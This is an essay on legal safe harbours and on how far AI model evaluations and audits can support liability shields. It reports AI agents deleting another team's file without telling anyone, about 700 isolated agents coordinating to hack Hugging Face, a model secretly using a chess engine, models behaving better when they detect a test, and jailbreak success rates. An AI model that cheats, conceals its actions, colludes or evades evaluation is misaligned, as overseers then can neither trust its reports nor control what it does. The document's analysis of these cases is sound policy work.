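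Still, the study shows a problem with giving legal credit for having a programme. By 2002, 98% of the employers studied had a complaints procedure, so a court could learn almost nothing about how safe a workplace was by checking whether it had one.

### Environmental violations

Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy under which it can reduce a company's fine for breaking an environmental rule if the company discovers, reports and corrects the violation. The company normally has 21 days to report the violation and 60 days to correct it, and must take steps to prevent it from happening again.

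If the company found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, the EPA waives all of the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If the company found it some other way, the EPA waives 75% of that part. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations, violations that caused serious actual harm, and violations that an inspector or a plaintiff would have uncovered anyway. It doesn't affect private lawsuits.

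Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The paper's 2008 version found that plants that had reported their own violations later had fewer incidents in which they released toxic chemicals, but the evidence was strong only for plants with clean records.

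This is the best evidence that any of these schemes reduced harm. But companies chose whether to report themselves, and a company that had just hired a better environmental manager might both report more violations and pollute less. Comparing similar plants reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The policy may also miss the violations that matter most. In *Big field, small potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations that companies had disclosed with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed ones were typically minor and less likely to involve emissions. According to Stafford (2007), more than 90% of the disclosed violations were reporting and record-keeping failures.

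A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a violation costs F to fix and carries a fine of P, and that inspectors have a probability p of finding it if the company stays silent. Suppose also that the EPA waives the whole fine if the company reports the violation. Reporting then costs F, while staying silent costs p × (F + P) on average. The company saves money by reporting only if

p > F / (F + P)

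If a company that reports a violation pays only to fix it, and one that is caught also pays a $100,000 fine, then a missing form that costs $1,000 to complete is worth reporting when the chance of discovery is above about 1%. A leaking process that costs $500,000 to repair is worth reporting only when that chance is above 83%. A larger fine for the leak would lower that threshold, but the company would still be more willing to report problems that are cheap to fix. An AI developer offered the same bargain would probably be much more willing to report a harmful response it could block with a filter than a flaw that required retraining the model.

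The calculation also shows that waiving fines achieves nothing if nobody inspects, because p is then zero and no company gains by reporting itself. Toffel and Short (2007) found that plants were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected or prosecuted them, though not all studies of the policy have found this link.

Inspections also seem to matter after a company has promised to police itself. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, many of which had made that promise. Plants were more likely to keep it when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a history of poor compliance were much less likely to follow through, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace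 ordinary enforcement.

Regulators tend to scrutinise companies less after they report their own violations. Toffel and Short's 2011 paper found that agencies shifted enforcement away from these companies, and Stafford's paper, *Should you turn yourself in?*, found that hazardous-waste facilities that had reported violations were less likely to be inspected later. Toffel and Short think the lighter treatment was justified because the companies had improved. But a company that expects less scrutiny could report a few harmless paperwork errors to keep inspectors away from something worse. Stafford raises the possibility that some disclosures are red herrings.

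### Medical guidelines

Doctors have long asked for a safe harbour that would protect them from malpractice claims if they had followed an approved clinical guideline. In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 malpractice claims closed in Oregon between 2002 and 2009 and asked how each would have ended under such a law. The law would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in only 1% of them, or about three claims.

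The low figure is less surprising given that the shield matters only when a guideline covers the disputed treatment, the doctor followed it, and the patient would otherwise have won. Doctors who follow good guidelines already have a strong defence, since they and their expert witnesses can use the guideline to show what competent care looks like.

Kachalia and colleagues still think the law might help patients if it led more doctors to follow guidelines. Their study couldn't test this because they applied a hypothetical law to treatment that had already taken place. Some doctors might have treated their patients differently if they had known about the law. The claims also came from one state, and most injured patients never make a claim.

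A legal shield that rarely changes the outcome seems a weak reason for doctors to change how they practise. The available survey evidence suggests that doctors don't overestimate its value, though they often overestimate their risk of being sued. *Defensive Medicine*, a review of ways to stop doctors ordering unnecessary tests, reports that doctors don't trust guidelines to protect them. It also notes that no state then had a safe-harbour law that could show whether doctors would trust one more. Maine had tried a limited version in the 1990s, covering a few specialties, but doctors hardly ever used it.

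American states have much more experience with caps on damages for losses such as pain and suffering, which protect doctors whether or not they follow a guideline. *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016) reports good evidence that caps substantially reduce average compensation and discourage some unnecessary tests and treatments. But the evidence on the quality of care is too mixed to support a conclusion, so it is unclear whether caps make patients more or less safe.

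The Oregon result probably understates how much a shield would help an AI developer. Doctors can learn what counts as reasonable care from thousands of guidelines and a long history of court decisions, so a statute adds little. An AI developer has far less guidance, and SB 813's original certificate would have protected it even where no standard addressed the danger that hurt someone. A shield limited to risks an evaluator had examined would be more like Oregon's.

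### Data breaches

Ohio adopted the best-known American safe harbour for cybersecurity in 2018. A company facing a tort claim that poor security led to a data breach has an affirmative defence if it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. Its required scale depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of the data, and the cost of better security. When a framework changes, the company has a year to update its programme.

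If someone sues, the company has to prove that its programme conformed to the framework and that it followed the programme, but it doesn't need an outside audit or a certificate. A court that takes this requirement seriously would look at whether the company installed its security updates and limited who could see the data, not just whether it had a written policy to do so. But that inquiry could take as long as an ordinary negligence trial.

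Other states have copied the idea with important changes:

- Utah's 2021 law offers a similar defence, but a company loses it if it knew of a threat, failed to deal with it in a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result.
- Connecticut's 2021 law protects a company with a suitable programme only from punitive damages.
- Iowa followed Ohio's approach in 2023.
- Tennessee's 2024 law protects companies from class actions over breaches unless they were grossly negligent or worse. It doesn't require them to have a security programme at all.
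- Texas limited its 2025 law to businesses with fewer than 250 employees and, like Connecticut, to punitive damages.

Florida's legislature passed a broader shield in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

Good evidence on whether these laws reduce breaches is hard to find. A researcher could compare breaches at companies in Ohio and neighbouring states before and after 2018, but the results would be difficult to interpret. A company with better security may detect and report more breaches. Large companies also hold data about people in every state, so they can't rely on Ohio's defence everywhere, and they have other reasons to adopt the same frameworks, including pressure from insurers and customers.

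The federal government's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, as NTIA explains, recommended a safe harbour as part of new liability rules for software. Those rules would stop software makers with market power from using contracts to escape all liability, and would require more care in high-risk uses. Software makers would therefore get some protection in exchange for taking on a liability they now avoid. By contrast, Ohio's law and the first version of SB 813 offered companies a defence without creating any new duty.

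### What the better schemes had in common

| Scheme | What earns the credit | What the company gains | Must it reveal its faults? | Who checks? | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment defence | Reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and an employee who unreasonably didn't use the safeguards | A defence against some victims' claims | No | A court, if someone sues | Complaints procedures often made things worse; training for managers helped |
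| EPA Audit Policy | Finding, reporting and correcting a violation | A smaller government fine | Yes | EPA and state inspectors | Companies that reported themselves improved, but mostly disclosed minor violations |
| Guideline safe harbour in Oregon (hypothetical) | Following an approved guideline | A defence against patients' claims | No | A court, if someone sues | None; it would have changed 1% of past claims |
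| Ohio cybersecurity law | Following a written programme based on a recognised framework | A defence against tort claims | No | A court, if someone sues | No clear evidence either way |

The EPA's policy is the only one of the four that requires a company to disclose violations it would rather hide. A written policy costs little and looks much the same at a careful company as at a careless one, whereas admitting and repairing a violation costs money, and the agency can check the repair. Disclosure also gives regulators new information, even if most of it concerns paperwork.

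Inspection matters just as much. Companies report their own violations partly because they expect someone to find them, and they keep their promises better when someone is watching. Employers, by contrast, have complaints procedures so that they can show them to a court years later. The judge is then considering one employee's case and may never learn how the procedure treated everyone else.

Four schemes are too few to show which feature made the difference. The EPA regulates pollution, which inspectors can measure, while harassment often happens in private. The results for training also show that a programme can reduce harm without anyone disclosing a fault to the government, if its content is right. But a court has to know which content is right, and the Supreme Court approved complaints procedures and training more than twenty years before Dobbin and Kalev published their results.

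The environmental evidence also supports a smaller benefit than most developers want. If OpenAI discovered that its chatbot gave dangerous advice about stopping medication, promptly told a regulator and fixed the problem, a rule modelled on the Audit Policy would reduce any fine. The parents of the woman with epilepsy could still sue for full damages. Since the policy excludes violations that cause serious actual harm, the company would probably not get the reduction if it reported the problem only after her death.

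Nobody has shown that disclosure and correction would still work if the reward were immunity from victims' claims. A bigger reward might lead companies to disclose more serious faults, because it would be worth more than the cost of fixing them. It might also make companies less careful, since they could avoid liability for a mistake by disclosing it.

Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour with some of these conditions, but it would protect researchers and auditors rather than developers. It would depend on good faith and responsible disclosure, like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed for researchers. Without this protection, an auditor might turn down the most dangerous models, because a lawsuit could cost it far more than its fee. Brundage and colleagues don't want blanket immunity, and they warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for a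 harm the audit covered.

They are more cautious about shields for developers. They think the case for one is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions couldn't plausibly have prevented. They write that giving a company a broad shield in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would be giving it "something for nothing". The Future Society, a non-profit that commented on NTIA's work, calls seeking an outside audit to escape liability "liability-washing".

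The Audit Policy would be hard to copy for AI. The EPA can fine a plant because the law limits its emissions, but few laws limit how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice, so a developer often has no violation to report. Correction is also less certain. An inspector can confirm that a plant has replaced a valve, but a model trained to refuse a dangerous question may still answer it when it is worded differently.

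## How much can an evaluation of an AI model prove?

An evaluation can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but no evaluation can yet prove that a model is safe. A passing result tells a court how one version behaved in a limited set of tests, and perhaps whether the developer followed its own rules. This is useful evidence about how careful the developer was, but much weaker evidence about how the model behaves across millions of conversations or after its next update.

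### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far people should trust an audit. An auditor at AAL-1 depends heavily on what the company tells it, while one at AAL-4 should be able to catch a company that is trying to deceive it.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
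| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, but not their inner workings; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between the company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
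| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

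When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. They thought AAL-2 might become possible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon.

The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 would matter in the epilepsy case. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks of testing it found no evidence that ChatGPT gives dangerous advice about medication. The auditor would largely have to trust OpenAI that the version it tested was the one patients were using. At AAL-2, the auditor would check this itself and repeat some of OpenAI's own tests to find out whether the company had reported only favourable results.

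An accurate audit can still mislead people who think it covers more than it does. A developer usually runs many models, so an auditor may examine the flagship while most users have a cheaper one. A model that is safe on its own may also be unsafe when combined with other software. For example, it may refuse a harmful request in a simple chat but carry it out when other software splits the job into many small steps. And the safeguards on a public product don't help if a thief can copy the model and run it without them.

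### Three evaluations from the second half of 2026

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a test in which three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger defences than the one AISI used in April, and that nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

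In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI reports testing both models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. This is the right way to find out what a model can do but, as AISI acknowledges, it doesn't show how often the public version would help an attacker.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises many other caveats in AISI's technical report, some of which would help each side in a legal dispute. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. It was small, had no real users, and ran entirely on the company's own machines, which is unusual today. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, AISI thought that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could have improved the models' results.

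The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

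Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it would also make them harder to challenge in court, because a victim's expert would want to see the questions. The number of runs also limits what the scores can prove. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. If there were only 125, a score of 0.8% would mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated once, which would be consistent with a true rate of nearly 4%. Chance doesn't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but it might explain a gap of one or two percentage points.

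METR, the non-profit evaluator, had unusually deep access to a much narrower subject. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI reading records of what the agents had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

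OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine. Earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack were out of scope. The records OpenAI first supplied were incomplete. It provided a fuller set after METR pointed this out, which METR says greatly strengthened the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. A court could learn a lot from this investigation about what happened in those weeks, but nothing about whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

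Judging by their published descriptions, all three evaluations are closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2. METR saw the kind of internal records that AAL-2 requires, but it spent six days on one incident, whereas AAL-2 calls for months of work on the company's wider practices.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

One successful break-in shows that a model can break into that network. Twelve successes in 12 runs also show that it does so reliably, since a model with a success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of such a streak. But by the same calculation, a model that failed all 12 runs could still have a true success rate as high as 22%. An ability that works one time in five is still dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying.

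A model may also fail a test because the evaluator stopped it too soon. GPT-6 Astra's median time to break into AISI's network was 42.6 hours, according to Zorz. An evaluator that stopped each run after a day would have recorded a failure in at least half of them. In its earlier tests, AISI plotted a model's progress against the computing it had used, instead of publishing a single score. A certificate stating that a model failed a hacking test proves little unless it also states how much time and computing the model was allowed.

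Results also depend on the choice of test. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the hardest category, "Elite". Yet it broke into AISI's hardest network every time. A developer that wanted to look safe could accurately quote Irregular's result, while a plaintiff could accurately quote AISI's.

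Careful developers word their conclusions accordingly. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the level its safety framework calls Critical. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The wording is honest, and OpenAI was right to prepare for the danger without waiting for proof.

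It can also be hard to decide what counts as a failure in a test of behaviour. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that measures a model's "ability" at chess while leaving a chess program within its reach. GPT-6 Astra used the program in all 20 games without admitting it. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the change is too large to be luck. A lawyer could call the first result either cheating or a reasonable reading of vague instructions.

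Evaluators also miss some misbehaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that evaluators usually rely on human inspection or another AI model to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. AISI checked its automated monitor against examples people had identified, but still treats its cheating rates as minimum estimates. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly presents its figures as what its tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. Some models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested, so they may behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

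### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot 3,000 independently chosen questions about medication and gets no dangerous answers. That sounds like strong evidence, and for many purposes it is. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is

(1 − p)^3000

Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 0.1%, but not lower ones. If people have 10 million similar conversations with the chatbot, there could be anywhere from zero to about 10,000 dangerous answers.

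If n trials produce no failures, they rule out failure rates above approximately 3/n. To lower the limit from 10,000 dangerous answers to 100, the evaluator would need about 300,000 clean trials. A computer can easily ask that many questions, but a person or a program has to judge the answers. If the judge misses half of the dangerous ones, the 3,000 clean trials rule out only rates above 0.2%, so there could still be 20,000 dangerous answers.

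The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluator wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, the chatbot might get every version of a question right or every version wrong. The evaluator would then in effect have 30 trials, and could rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The questions must resemble what patients ask, too. Someone who has discussed her epilepsy with a chatbot for weeks may get a different answer from an evaluator who asks a single, clearly worded question.

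Random sampling is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because attackers look for the questions that work. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, attackers got past the safeguards of GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, in 0.3% of attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 times would be about 95% likely to succeed at least once. An evaluator can therefore say more about accidental harm, such as bad medical advice, than about what a determined attacker could achieve. Yet Dean Ball's proposal would give certified developers immunity for misuse.

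### What a pass means after someone has been hurt

A pass is more informative before an accident than after one. In the earlier worked example, a model had a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If it passes the thorough evaluation, which finds 80% of such flaws, the chance falls to about 2.2%. If it passes the lax evaluation, which finds 10%, the chance falls only to about 9.1%, so a hospital choosing a model would want to know which evaluation it had passed.

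By the time a case reaches court, though, somebody has been hurt. If the records show that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, it doesn't help much to know that such advice is rare. The pass is then relevant to whether a careful developer would have found the problem before release. It is good evidence that the flaw was hard to find if the evaluation was thorough and covered medication, but no evidence of that if the evaluation left medication out.

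A developer may have been careless even if its model's failure rate is only 0.1%. If a cheap filter would have prevented most of the 10,000 dangerous answers, a jury could reasonably decide that the developer should have installed it.

### What happens when the model changes

A developer can change how its product behaves without changing the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. The developer might relax a filter, give the model a new tool, or send some users' questions to a different model at busy times. Any of these changes could make a medication test out of date within a day.

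Models can also change while keeping the same name. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that rise could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A certificate that identified the model only by name would have covered both versions.

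Tests can also go out of date. AISI had expected its hardest network to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Now that two models solve it every time, evaluators can't use it to tell which of them is more dangerous, or how much more capable the next model is. If a legislature wrote a particular test into a statute, the test would probably be useless within a year or two.

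### The comparison with financial audits

Supporters of AI audits often cite financial auditing as a model, and in some ways it is a good one. Accountants have detailed standards, and readers know what each kind of opinion means. Auditors give an unqualified opinion if they think the accounts are fair, a qualified one if one part is wrong or impossible to check, and an adverse one if the accounts as a whole are misleading. If they can't get enough evidence, they may decline to give an opinion. AI evaluators have no equivalent of this last option, which would be useful when a developer refuses access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as accounting standards already allow.

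Accountants also distinguish "reasonable" assurance, which requires a full audit, from "limited" assurance, which requires only a quicker review. AAL-1 belongs in the limited category, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions wouldn't call it an audit. In the WorldCom case, Judge Cote treated the comfort letters as useful evidence but not a defence in themselves, and a court could sensibly treat an AAL-1 report the same way.

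AI evaluators have much less to build on than accountants do. According to Brundage and colleagues, no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for auditing a frontier developer. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. Accountants have working rules about how large an error must be before it matters, but AI evaluators haven't agreed how large a change in a model should trigger a new evaluation.

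Evaluating an AI model is also harder than auditing accounts in a way that better standards won't fix. A financial auditor examines a year that has already ended, while people want an AI evaluator to predict how a product will behave next month, with users and attackers who haven't tried it yet.

US inspectors still find many bad financial audits, despite the profession's standards. The public also tends to assume that a clean audit guarantees there is no fraud, which auditors have never promised. People would probably misread an AI certificate in the same way, taking "certified" to mean "safe".

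### Courts already use imperfect experts

However, courts regularly rely on imperfect expert evidence. Doctors may disagree about what caused an injury, and engineers about why a bridge collapsed, but courts still consider their testimony. American federal judges consider factors such as whether anyone has tested an expert's method and how often it goes wrong, and then let the other side cross-examine. An AI evaluation with a published method and a stated error rate might be better evidence than much of what juries already hear.

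This argument strongly supports letting juries hear about evaluations but only weakly supports a shield, because courts can tolerate imperfect evidence mainly when the other side can challenge it. The parents' lawyers could ask how many questions about epilepsy drugs the evaluator tried, which version of the model it tested, and who decided what the evaluation would cover. Immunity for any certified model would make those questions irrelevant. A presumption of reasonable care would still allow them, but the parents would have to pay an expert to answer them, and that expert might need access to a model OpenAI had since withdrawn.

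The reply also holds only if judges and juries can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and the employment cases give reason to doubt that they can. A failure rate of 0.1% looks more scientific than a grievance procedure, so a court may be even less inclined to question it.

### Which claims an evaluation can support, and for how long

| Claim | What would support it | When it should lapse |
|---|---|---|
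| This version can do something dangerous | One success that other testers can repeat | Never for this version; assume later versions can do it too, until someone tests them |
| Evaluators looked for a dangerous ability and didn't find it | A serious attempt, with the methods and budget stated | When the model changes, or better ways of drawing out the ability appear |
| In ordinary use, dangerous answers are rarer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 clean, independent and realistic trials of the product people use | When the model, its safeguards or its typical users change |
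| The developer ran its tests and followed its rules before release | Original records, interviews and a repeat of some tests | At the next release, which needs its own check |
| The model is safe | Nothing available today | Nobody should certify this |

An AI certificate should have a fixed expiry date, but that isn't enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the product. A material change to any of these would downgrade the certificate until the auditor had reviewed the change. Connecticut's pilot leaves verifiers to work out much of this detail.

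A developer should be able to repair a dangerous fault at once without losing its certificate, with the evaluator rerunning an automated set of tests within days. Cancelling the certificate after every change would punish quick repairs, and a developer that discovered its model giving bad medication advice might wait for the evaluator before fixing it. A new model or a powerful new tool would need a full evaluation before the certificate covered it. Matters that change more slowly, such as who can stop a release, could be reviewed once or twice a year.

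The developer would also have to record which version each user had on which day. If the woman with epilepsy consulted ChatGPT over several weeks, she may have used more than one version, and an evaluation of the first would be weak evidence about the advice she got from the last.

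## Who should be liable when an evaluation is wrong?

An evaluator should be liable for careless work, but only up to an amount it can insure or pay. Without any liability, it loses little by being careless, and if the developer is protected too, an injured person may have no one to sue. But an evaluator facing unlimited liability may write reports to protect itself or refuse the work. The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill that would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). It would give IVOs almost complete immunity if a catastrophe follows, but would leave developers liable.

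### How victims could be left with no one to sue

Ohio's bill HB 628 would give a verified developer a presumption against tort liability for harms in the risk category that the independent verification organization (IVO) checked, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report that Fathom funded. A victim could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer committed intentional misconduct, misled the IVO, or hid a serious risk it discovered later.

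Suppose Ohio and Congress both passed their bills, and one organisation held both licences. Suppose it then carelessly verified a model's defences against hacking, and criminals used the model to shut down several hospitals, killing 60 people. Proof that the developer was careless wouldn't overcome the Ohio presumption, and federal law would bar the families from suing the organisation for carelessness. They could still sue the criminals if they could be found.

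| | Evaluator liable for carelessness | Evaluator immune |
|---|---|---|
| Developer liable for carelessness | Victims can sue both | Victims can sue the developer (the FRONTIER Act alone) |
| Developer protected | Victims can sue the evaluator, which may not be able to pay | Victims can sue neither for carelessness (the FRONTIER Act plus Ohio's bill) |

On its own, the FRONTIER Act does not protect developers from liability, and it preserves state laws that apply to everyone, so the families could still sue the developer for ordinary negligence. But the developer might not be able to pay. CSIS reports that OpenAI has about $300m of insurance, less than a third of the $1bn in property damage that would count as a catastrophe under the bill.

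### What the FRONTIER Act protects

Section 5(q) of the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives makes an IVO immune from all claims for loss connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The main condition is that the IVO held a licence when it did the assessment. The immunity doesn't depend on the quality of the IVO's work, and an IVO that later loses its licence apparently keeps its immunity for earlier assessments.

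The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. An evaluator could easily be reckless without meeting this definition. There is no exception for property damage, so a company that lost $2bn in a cyberattack couldn't sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied.

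Victims who qualify for the exception would still have a difficult case. They must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance can't be found to have committed it. Victims also can't demand the IVO's internal documents until the court has ruled on any motion to dismiss. Until then they would have little beyond the published assessment, which the developer may redact. They couldn't get the government's copy through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts it.

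The immunity applies only to catastrophes, which the bill defines as single incidents causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage. Families could sue a careless IVO over an accident that killed 40 people but not over one that killed 60. The epilepsy case would fall outside the immunity, though the parents would struggle to show that an IVO hired to assess catastrophic risks owed their daughter a duty of care.

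The House had not amended the bill by 9 September 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two committees. The June discussion draft may have offered broader immunity. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office describes IVOs under that draft as immune from claims of loss from any model they had audited, and mentions no exception. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office covers the July bill but does not mention the immunity.

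### Why protect evaluators?

An IVO might charge a few million dollars a year to assess a developer whose model could cause billions in damage, so it might refuse to assess the most dangerous models for fear of being sued.

It would also have trouble buying insurance. According to CSIS, specialist AI insurers offer at most $25m to $50m of cover per customer. More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and regulators have approved over 80% of these requests.

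Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duty to hire an IVO begins only after the government has licensed one with the capacity to take on clients. If no evaluators applied for a license, the duty would never start. Immunity for evaluators might therefore lead to more evaluations, even if each one was somewhat less careful.

Fairness is another argument for holding the developer liable, since it builds the model, decides when to release it, and keeps most of the revenue. If it remains fully liable, victims may not need a claim against the evaluator, a much smaller company that tried to find the danger and failed.

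### Lenient reports get more protection than harsh ones

The immunity is badly matched to these worries. An IVO may fear that a developer will sue it over a harsh report, for instance for driving away customers. Section 5(q) wouldn't protect the IVO then, because the loss comes from the report, not from a catastrophe. The section would protect an IVO that passed a model too easily, since a catastrophe is then more likely to follow. A legislature worried about lawsuits against honest evaluators would protect good-faith criticism first.

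The bill protects the wrong evaluators in another way. The auditor that does the bill's yearly compliance check gets no immunity unless it is also the licensed IVO, even though its job is narrower and probably less risky than the IVO's. It is unclear whether a specialist subcontractor, such as a laboratory that tests for biological dangers, is immune, because the bill gives it all the IVO's obligations but the immunity provision mentions only the IVO.

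Supporters such as Fathom reply that an IVO immune from liability could still lose its licence. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also expects developers to avoid IVOs with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer could avoid a slow, expensive IVO because it was thorough.

IVOs would also have very few customers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute post about the bill, estimates that about five companies are large enough to need an IVO. Losing one could shrink an IVO's possible market by a fifth, whereas the IVO might lose its licence only after a disaster. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines of up to $1m a day apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO would risk losing its licence and perhaps being prosecuted under the general law against lying to the government.

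### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies had a similar exemption for 28 years. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the companies selling bonds usually pay them. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes experts liable for careless errors. In 1982 the SEC exempted recognised agencies from this liability because it wanted companies to include ratings in their prospectuses.

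The agencies then gave their highest rating, AAA, to thousands of securities backed by risky American mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the 2008 crisis for Congress, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. We can't blame the exemption for all of this, because the agencies also used poor models and many investors failed to ask questions.

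Even so, the rating agencies had less protection than the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, sued them under state law for negligent misrepresentation after losing money on complex investments with top ratings. A California appeals court let the case continue in 2014. Standard & Poor's settled for $125m and Moody's for $130m. Section 5(q) would block a comparable claim against an IVO after an AI catastrophe.

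Weil argues that IVOs would repeat the rating agencies' conflict of interest. CSIS replies that the agencies were "supervised by no one", while IVOs would need a public licence. That is nearly right for most of the housing boom, although Congress gave the SEC power to inspect rating agencies in 2006. CSIS's argument also depends heavily on the licensing body, because supervision would have to provide most of the accountability that liability provides elsewhere.

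### What happened when Congress removed the exemption

The Dodd-Frank Act repealed the exemption in July 2010. After that, an agency's rating could appear in a prospectus only if the agency agreed to be named as an expert, which would make it liable under section 11, and the large agencies refused.

This caused an immediate problem for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans, such as car loans. SEC rules required the prospectus to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. Without the agencies' consent, companies couldn't obey both rules, and sales to the public stalled. Within a day or so of the repeal, the SEC told Ford's finance company that it wouldn't take action if the company left the ratings out. The relief was supposed to last six months, but the SEC extended it indefinitely. Investors went on using the ratings, and the agencies avoided the new liability.

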